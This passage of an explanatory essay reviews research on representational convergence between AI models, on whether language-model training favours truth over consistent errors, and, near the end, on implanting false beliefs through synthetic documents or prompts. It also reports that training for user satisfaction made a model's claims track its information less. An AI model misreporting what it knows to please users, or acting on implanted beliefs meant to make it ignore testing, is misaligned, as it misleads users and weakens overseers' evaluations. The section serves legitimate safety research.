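The second step is the ring road problem with clusters in place of towns. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match 20 clusters in one model with 20 in the other, and the search sometimes finds a poor match, so Dar ran the first two steps 30 times and combined the results. The whole procedure took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while Dar says vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics chip.

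The same kind of test, run on 8,192 new passages, measured how often each method's translated embedding was closest to the other model's embedding of the same passage. The table gives the percentages for six of the 20 combinations of models.

| From | To | Without translation | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE | E5 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Granite | GTR | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Stella | GTR | 0 | 100 | 96 |
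| GTE | GTR | 0 | 91 | 98 |
| GTR | E5 | 0 | 84 | 98 |
| E5 | GTR | 0 | 82 | 96 |

GTE and E5 both build on BERT, an earlier model, and their embeddings match without any translation. The results in the other rows are more impressive because GTR builds on a different model, and guessing would succeed once in 8,192 attempts. The translated embeddings also keep a good deal of meaning. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron, and for some pairs of models, another program could use the translated embeddings to extract information about up to 80% of the emails.

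vec2vec's training passages came from Wikipedia and from questions that people had typed into a search engine. It still worked well on tweets, with an accuracy of at least 87% for 18 of the 20 combinations of models, but it did much worse on medical records. There, its accuracy between models with different origins ranged from 1% to 60%. Translating to or from the text embeddings of CLIP, a model trained partly on images, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times for each pair and kept the best result. It also needed a lot of data. With 10,000 embeddings from one of the models it matched 1% of passages, and with 50,000 it matched 81%.

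The main weakness of these experiments for studying convention is that they varied hardly any conventions. All the passages were in English, and both models' passages came from the same collection. The results show that separately trained networks organise English text in nearly the same way. Some of that shared organisation must come from the world, but some could come from English.

### Matching pictures to words blind

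Pictures don't contain English, so a match between pictures and words would be better evidence. Dominik Schnaus and colleagues worked towards such a match in *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), which Dar cites as an inspiration. In principle, comparing two tables of similarities could work here too. If pictures of cats look more like pictures of dogs than like pictures of ships, and the word "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "ship", a program may be able to work out which group of pictures goes with which word.

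Some evidence suggests that the two layouts are compatible. Huh and colleagues cite Merullo and colleagues (2022), who connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear formula and found that the combination did well at captioning pictures and answering questions about them. They also cite Sorscher and colleagues (2022), who mapped the embeddings of words for visible things onto the embeddings of pictures of those things while preserving the distances. Such mappings show that a match exists, but finding it without known pairs is harder, especially in a small set. In a set of ten things, each has only nine relations by which to identify it, and swapping cats with dogs, or cars with lorries, would barely change those relations, just as a translator could exchange one number word for another.

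### How much agreement chance produces

Many studies of convergence report a single similarity score for two models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common.

The effect is largest for scores that use all the similarities at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that two unrelated models each describe n items with d random numbers. Pick one of the d numbers from each model. Across the n items, the square of their correlation will average 1/(n − 1), just by luck. There are d × d such combinations, so luck contributes about d²/n in total. CKA then divides by a measure of how much each model's own numbers vary, which is about d in this case, and that leaves

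chance score for CKA ≈ d/n

When d is not small compared with n, the divisor grows too, and the chance score is closer to d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, two unrelated models with 1,024 random numbers per item would score about 0.5, and two with 4,096 would score about 0.8. The numbers in a real model are correlated with one another, which lowers these scores, but the chance score is still higher for wider models.

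Counting shared neighbours avoids most of this. If a picture has k neighbours among the n − 1 others, and a second model picks k neighbours at random, each of its picks has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the first list. So

chance score for shared neighbours = k/(n − 1)

For ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures this is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, and it doesn't depend on the width of the models at all.

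A second problem is that deeper networks can appear more similar by chance. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 30-layer networks give 900 comparisons and two 10-layer networks give 100, and the highest of 900 scores produced by chance tends to be higher than the highest of 100.

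Gröger and colleagues corrected both problems by shuffling. They assigned the captions to the wrong pictures at random, repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers, and did this many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed score − cut-off) / (1 − cut-off), or 0 if this is negative

If the observed score is 0.60 and the cut-off is 0.50, for example, the calibrated score is 0.20.

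Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another measure, based on overall shape, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Sufficiently large video models showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

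They describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one. The main evidence for the original claim was a count of shared neighbours, so most of it still holds after the correction. The correction does remove the support for a stronger reading, in which models agree on the overall layout of everything they represent.

### Neighbours, distances and attributes

The contrast between local and global agreement may be misleading. CKA uses exact distances, which counting neighbours ignores, so the two measures differ in more than scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests the same 204 pairs of models in a way that separates the effect of scale from the effect of using exact distances.

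For a global measure that ignores distances, You and colleagues used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all 1,024 items into one network with the smallest total length. They counted how many of the 1,023 links two models shared. This overlap also rose with model size and remained after calibration, and it correlated very closely with the count of shared neighbours (rank correlation 0.968). The close correlation is partly expected because the tree is also a partly local measure. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

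They then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight if the two models disagreed about its length:

weight = exp( −|difference in log distance| / τ )

With τ at 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other counts for 39% of its full weight. At this setting, the two overlaps kept 39% and 35% of their original values on average. With τ at 0.01, they kept less than 6%. A stricter test has to give lower scores, so these drops mean little on their own. The trend with model size is more informative. The strict scores rose much less as models grew, which suggests that larger models agree better about which things belong together, but much less clearly about how far apart those things are.

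Bangachev and colleagues explain this by supposing that an embedding is roughly the sum of a few directions, one for each of a thing's attributes. Two models may both represent a dog as an animal, a pet and furry, but one may give "pet" more weight. Both will then put dogs near cats, but at different distances. To test this, they rewrote the embedding of each picture and caption as a combination of a few features from a list of 16,384 that a small network had learned. The rewritten embeddings usually had more neighbours in common across models than the originals did, especially when one model used pictures and the other text.

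They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The differences shrank roughly in proportion to the square root of a word's frequency, as random errors do when a sample grows, so a word four times as common would show about half the difference. The pattern held when they compared only words of the same part of speech. It also fits the evidence that rare facts transfer weakly between languages. However, the largest model in the study had four billion parameters, and much larger ones might agree about rare words too.

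### Agreement without learning

Shuffling the items corrects for chance agreement, but not for agreement that comes from giving two networks the same input. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions. Pairs of trained models had an average CKA of 0.61, while pairs of untrained models with random parameters averaged 0.86. Two problems that contain many of the same words can produce similar activity in any network of this type, even an untrained one.

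Usama and Chang also found more agreement on problems that most of the models got wrong (0.90) than on those that most got right (0.83). If agreement came from an accurate picture of reality, it should have been higher on the problems they got right, as it was for the mathematical problems. The 0.90 and 0.83 are uncalibrated CKA scores from about 200 problems in each group, and chance scores are high with so few problems. But the neighbour counts differed in the same direction (0.65 and 0.58), and chance would give only about 0.02. Agreement was much lower in the later layers, where the models prepare their answers, so at least some of the resemblance lies in how the models process a question.

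This objection is strongest for comparisons between language models given the same text. It hardly applies to comparisons between a vision model given pictures and a language model given captions, because untrained versions of these models would have no input in common.

The design of the networks also affects whether models agree. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports on models that learned to predict what happens in five simulated control tasks, each starting from a different pretrained vision network. Those built on transformers, the design behind most language models, became more alike during training. The one built on a ResNet, an older design, did not become more like them, which suggests that the tasks alone do not determine the representation.

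Landau and Keren connect the calibration results with the disjunction problem. Larger models can learn more accidental correlations, so part of the reported agreement may not reflect a common reality.

### A common human point of view

Even when agreement between models is real and comes from training, the world itself may not be the cause. Ramidi and Scharp accept that representations align but reject the Platonic explanation. They object that the derivation ends in the probabilities of events, which are not a representation, so representations can't converge on them. Someone's knowledge of the probabilities would be a representation, but they say that Huh and colleagues never describe it. Huh and colleagues do propose a candidate, which is a set of embeddings whose dot products equal the pointwise mutual information between events. The question is then whether real models have such embeddings,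 and the evidence on distances suggests that they have them only roughly.

A rival explanation is that models agree because people made all their data. People have similar bodies, share much of their culture and live on one planet. Photographers point their cameras at faces, dogs and mountains, usually from eye level, and writers write about the same things. The study of colours is especially open to this explanation. Ordinary cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, so the photographs, the words and the scale of perception all depend on human vision. Bees see ultraviolet light but not red, and a camera built for them would produce a different arrangement of colours. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, which is that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people.

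One reply is that a point of view can be limited and still be accurate. Language models represent the layout of the stars as seen from Earth. A distant observer would see different constellations, but the angles between the stars are correct from here. Similarly, human interests could determine which parts of the world the models agree about without making the models wrong about them. This argument works well for stars but less well for customs and mistakes that people share.

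Huh and colleagues leave room for another reply by noting that an "event" in their derivation could be anything the different records have in common, not just a physical state of the world. On this reading, models converge on the source of the human record, including human habits and interests. This claim is much easier to defend, but weaker than the mention of reality suggests.

Data that people didn't shape would help decide the matter, but so far these studies include little of it. Even the simulated control tasks were designed by humans. Whale communication would be a better test. If someone translated it without parallel data, human bodies and human culture could not explain its match with human language, although living on the same planet still might.

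## Consistent falsehoods in training text

Models that agree with one another could all have learned the same human mistakes. A more hopeful view is that training filters out mistakes, because truth is easier to compress than error. The problem 17 × 24 has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so a model that finds short descriptions should learn the rules of multiplication and treat the wrong answers as noise.

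That argument works only if the errors are random. Suppose a text contains 5,000 wrong answers, each wrong in one of 16 equally likely ways. Storing which mistake occurred takes log₂ 16, or 4 bits, per answer, and 20,000 bits in total. But if all the mistakes follow from one false rule, a model has to store only that rule, which may take no more space than the true one. In a two-part code, the false rule would then count as a pattern rather than noise.

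### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, tested this by training small language models on step-by-step solutions to problems in arithmetic, algebra and calculus. Each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In one version of the text, each wrong solution contained a random error, which might give 2x + 11. In the other, all wrong solutions to the same type of problem followed one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5.

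Krestnikov then listed every wrong answer that the errors could produce and calculated the correct answer's share of the probability:

share = P(correct answer) / [P(correct answer) + P(all listed wrong answers)]

Half the solutions in the text are correct, so a model that only matches the text's frequencies scores 50%, as would a perfect predictor. Prediction loss therefore doesn't directly reward favouring correct solutions, and any score above 50% must come from how networks learn.

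With 86 million parameters, the share was 59.0% against random errors. Against the consistent rule, it was 49.3%, counting only problems whose right and wrong answers had the same length, because the false rule tended to give slightly shorter answers and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. In a second text, where each problem appeared only once, with either a right or a wrong answer, the share was 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against the consistent rule.

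Results for smaller models are harder to interpret, because a low score can mean that a model is bad at the problems rather than that it favours the false answers. At 3.5 million parameters, the share against random errors was only 18.6%, but models of that size hadn't mastered the mathematics. Even when trained only on correct answers, they scored 64.1% in a similar test, where the ideal is 100%, compared with 99.7% for models with 86 million parameters.

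When errors outnumbered correct answers, random errors and errors that followed a rule had different effects. With four random errors for every correct answer, the correct answer had a share of 36.1% in the 86-million-parameter model, compared with the 20% expected if the model matched the frequencies in its training text. But when 80% of the solutions followed a false rule, the smallest models ranked the false answer above the correct one 90% of the time.

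### Why comparing pairs exaggerates the preference

A more common way to measure such a preference is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the correct answer and to one wrong answer. This is misleading when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten wrong ones. It has no overall preference for the truth, but every comparison would show one, because the correct answer is ten times as probable as any single wrong answer.

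In the 86-million-parameter models, the correct answer had a share of 59.0% when Krestnikov counted every wrong answer to a problem, and 77.6% when only one was counted. The correct answer ranked above the wrong one in 87.4% of pairs. The pairwise figures, 77.6% and 87.4%, therefore overstate the excess above 50% by a factor of three to four.

This correction removed the main evidence that compression was responsible. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that the preference for correct answers grew as the false system became more complicated. The smallest models ranked the correct answer higher in 46.6% of pairs with one false rule and in 88.3% with ten. But ten rules also divide the probability among more wrong answers. When Krestnikov counted all of them, the correct answer's share fell from 47.9% with one rule to 38.7% with ten.

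A second test varied how many constants the model would have to store to apply a false rule.

| Constants in the false rule | Share against one wrong answer | Share against all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 51.9% |
| 16 | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 71.8% | 51.3% |

The last column doesn't rise, although it should if models favoured whatever has the shorter description. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference depends on the length of the false system's description, and now offers compression only as an interpretation of the results.

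The first row of the table is also the only case where a consistent false rule did worse than the correct answer. The correct answer had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and a larger share in smaller models. Right and wrong answers were almost equally long, so length doesn't explain the result. Because of this exception, we can't say that training never filters out a consistent error, though nobody knows which property of this rule caused it.

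### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov repeated the comparison on new problems, using models of a more recent design with up to 3.08 billion parameters. The new comparison also included two kinds of error that fell between random and fully regular. In the first, the wrong answer to a multiplication was the right answer plus one of ten offsets, depending on the last digit of one of the numbers. If numbers ending in 7 had an offset of 3, for example, 17 × 4 would come to 71 instead of 68. In the second, the error depended on the sum of all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned this rule.

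| Wrong answers in the training text | 418 million parameters | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 56.8% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| Error depends on the sum of all the numbers | 56.1% | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| One consistent rule | 50.2% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Offset depends on one digit | 44.7% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

The first two rows show similar results, although the errors in the second follow a strict rule. The results seem to depend on whether the model can predict the error from the problem, not on whether a rule exists. This is compatible with an explanation based on compression, since a predictable error takes fewer bits to encode, but the experiment didn't measure compression separately.

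It is uncertain whether the fourth row shows that the models came to give false answers more probability than true ones. When only the correct answer and the wrong answer given by the rule are compared, a 474-million-parameter model gave the correct one 65.1% of their combined probability. The correct answer's overall share fell below 50% because the model also gave some probability to other wrong answers, which could mean only that its arithmetic predictions had become less certain.

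All these models are far smaller than commercial ones and trained on half-false text about a narrow subject. The random-error result is also modest, at five to nine points above frequency matching.

### Falsehood as relabelling

The experiment most relevant to linguistic convention used Wikipedia. Krestnikov replaced the names in half the paragraphs, always using the same substitute for each name. Models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters then ranked the original version of a new paragraph above the altered one in only 45.9% to 48.7% of cases. Each paragraph had only one altered version, so the problem with pairwise scores doesn't arise. However, the altered versions were about 28 characters longer on average, and very few pairs had equal lengths.

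When the substitutes were random, the model ranked the original first about 70% of the time. A typical paragraph had eight names to replace, which allowed so many false versions that a model matching only frequencies would have ranked the original first almost every time. The 70% figure is therefore not evidence of a preference for truth, and Krestnikov draws no conclusion from it.

Consistently swapping two names relabels the things they refer to. Suppose "France" and "Japan" were swapped in every text ever written. Readers would learn that Paris is the capital of Japan, that Japan borders Spain and that Japan had a revolution in 1789. These sentences are false to us, but someone who had learned the language from those texts would use "Japan" for the country we call France, and would be right about its capital, neighbours and history. No one could tell from the texts whether their writers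 had false beliefs about two countries or a different convention for naming them. The prediction loss would hardly change, as with replacing "dog".

The false rule for brackets can be reinterpreted in the same way. If the writers always expand a(b + c) to ab + c, they may be bad at algebra. Or they may be using a notation in which brackets don't group anything and multiplication applies only to the first term, which would make all their expansions correct.

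A model trained on a mixture of original and altered paragraphs is much like one trained on English and German. It can learn both systems and use the first few names in a paragraph to tell which one applies. It can infer from the statistics that there are two systems, but not which of them is English.

Some consistent falsehoods do more than relabel things. If texts placed Tokyo in western Europe but were otherwise unchanged, this claim would conflict with what they report about its time zone, its earthquakes and the length of flights from London. Exchanging two names can't remove those conflicts, because the claim changes how Tokyo is related to other things. An incomplete exchange of "France" and "Japan" would also leave traces. Texts that kept "French" in its old place would describe a Japan full of French people, and any unchanged text would still put Paris in France. Someone who already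 knew which country each name should refer to could also detect the exchange from photographs, maps or a visit.

### Clashes that appear in the text

Krestnikov tried to create conflicts by adding steps that checked the result of a false rule against another kind of calculation. Models with 3.5 million parameters then ranked the correct solution higher 70.9% of the time, up from 47.2%, and models with 86 million did so 60.5% of the time, up from 51.4%. Some of the improvement may be an artefact, because these scores compare only two answers at a time and Krestnikov didn't measure the correct answer's full share of the probability.

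A logical contradiction alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a model favor correct answers. In another experiment, false addition gave results one too high and false subtraction gave results two too low. Under these rules, adding 3 to 7 gives 11, but subtracting 3 from 11 gives 6 instead of the original 7. The model ranked the correct solution higher in only 49.0% of pairs. Noticing the contradiction doesn't improve a model's predictions unless the training text includes a comparison of the two results.

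Models also have an incentive to track truth because reliable statements tend to occur together in ordinary text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a very simple one-layer network on artificial text in which true statements appeared with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The network came to represent the two kinds differently because distinguishing them lowered the prediction loss. Similarly, a claim about vaccines in a medical textbook helps predict the next claim in it. But this incentive only leads a model to group statements that occur together. False statements that support one another could form their own group without being marked as false.

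### Errors that people repeat

Popular misconceptions are predictable errors. People who believe that a broken mirror brings bad luck nearly always say the bad luck lasts seven years. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because it is probable in the training text. The paper presents 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects including health, law and superstition. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3 instructed to be truthful, avoided false statements in 58% of its answers, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

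Larger models generally gave more false answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass and that you wouldn't be able to see anything. The largest replied that you would have seven years of bad luck. One would expect this if the errors came from imitation, because larger models imitate their training text better.

Lin and colleagues had chosen over half the questions partly because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the models might have failed for some other reason, such as odd phrasing. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on the trivia. The decline with size on the original questions also appeared in a second family of models, which had not been used to choose the questions.

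The pattern has since reversed. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), the benchmark's developers reported that the most capable models now often score highest. This also seems to hold for base models, which have only learned to predict text. Many web pages debunk the superstition about mirrors, so a larger model may be better at recognising that a serious question about it calls for a sceptical answer. Some models may also have been trained on the benchmark's questions. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that these questions have leaked into training data.

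High scores on the multiple-choice versions are also weaker evidence than they look. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, found that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on an older version without seeing the questions. The developers responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. However, *Judging by the cover* (September 2026) reports that six features of an answer's style are enough to pick the true one 68.9% of the time. For example, 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. Removing the pairs in which style was most revealing left 476 of 790 and lowered the accuracy to 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that some of the reference answers are also wrong or out of date.

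Some newer tests measure how well a model avoids guessing when it lacks a fact, rather than how well it avoids repeating errors that are common in its training text. For example, AA-Omniscience, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise a refusal to answer.

### What later training changes

Companies train their chatbots further after pretraining, often on human judgements of their answers. The TruthfulQA developers found that base models score well below chat models of similar general ability. Much of a chatbot's truthfulness therefore probably comes from this later training, and isn't evidence that predicting text favours the truth.

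Later training can also have the opposite effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's claims followed the information it had received, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training for user satisfaction, the figure fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts hadn't fallen as much, so the training had mostly changed what the model reported rather than what it had learned.

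### False facts implanted by training

Safety researchers want to know whether a model can acquire a new falsehood that conflicts with what it has already learned, because they would like to make a model behave as if, for example, nobody were testing it. One method is to train the model on many artificial documents that all treat a false claim as true.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents for each false claim, along with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then looked for the claim's effects in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintenance. Models generally used the implanted claims in such tasks, and their output continued to support most of the claims through four rounds of argument with another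 model. Longer reasoning made little difference. The reasoning of a second model, Qwen3-32B, included the fact that 350°F is the common advice, but its answer was still 450°F.

Claims that contradicted basic science were much more fragile. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a passage. Such a law conflicts with what the model has read elsewhere about orbits, tides and the length of the year. Slocum and colleagues tried to limit these conflicts by writing several paragraphs of background for each claim, describing a world in which it was true. A false baking temperature needs far less support, because few other facts depend on it.

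The claims' plausibility also affected how the models represented them. Probes trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones classified most of the implanted claims as true. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false claims and trained new probes to tell them apart. The new probes detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Even where the probes succeeded, they may have detected an effect of the artificial documents' wording rather than disbelief, because those documents used more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do.

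Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any claim that appears in a special field in its instructions. The training data covered thousands of false claims, and each document was paired with the claim it assumed. On simple questions about claims not used in training, the model acted on the claim without attributing it to the instructions 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were much less prominent in its internal activity than in the original model's. When challenged, however, it abandoned the claim more often than models each trained on a single claim. The questions and the training claims came from the same generator, so the 86% rate may not hold for other kinds of claim.

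Models trained on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, a side effect that the new method largely avoided. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by having models complete the text "Is e real or fictional? It is", where e was a real thing, a famous fiction such as Hogwarts, or a fiction the researchers had invented, such as the Ondari River.
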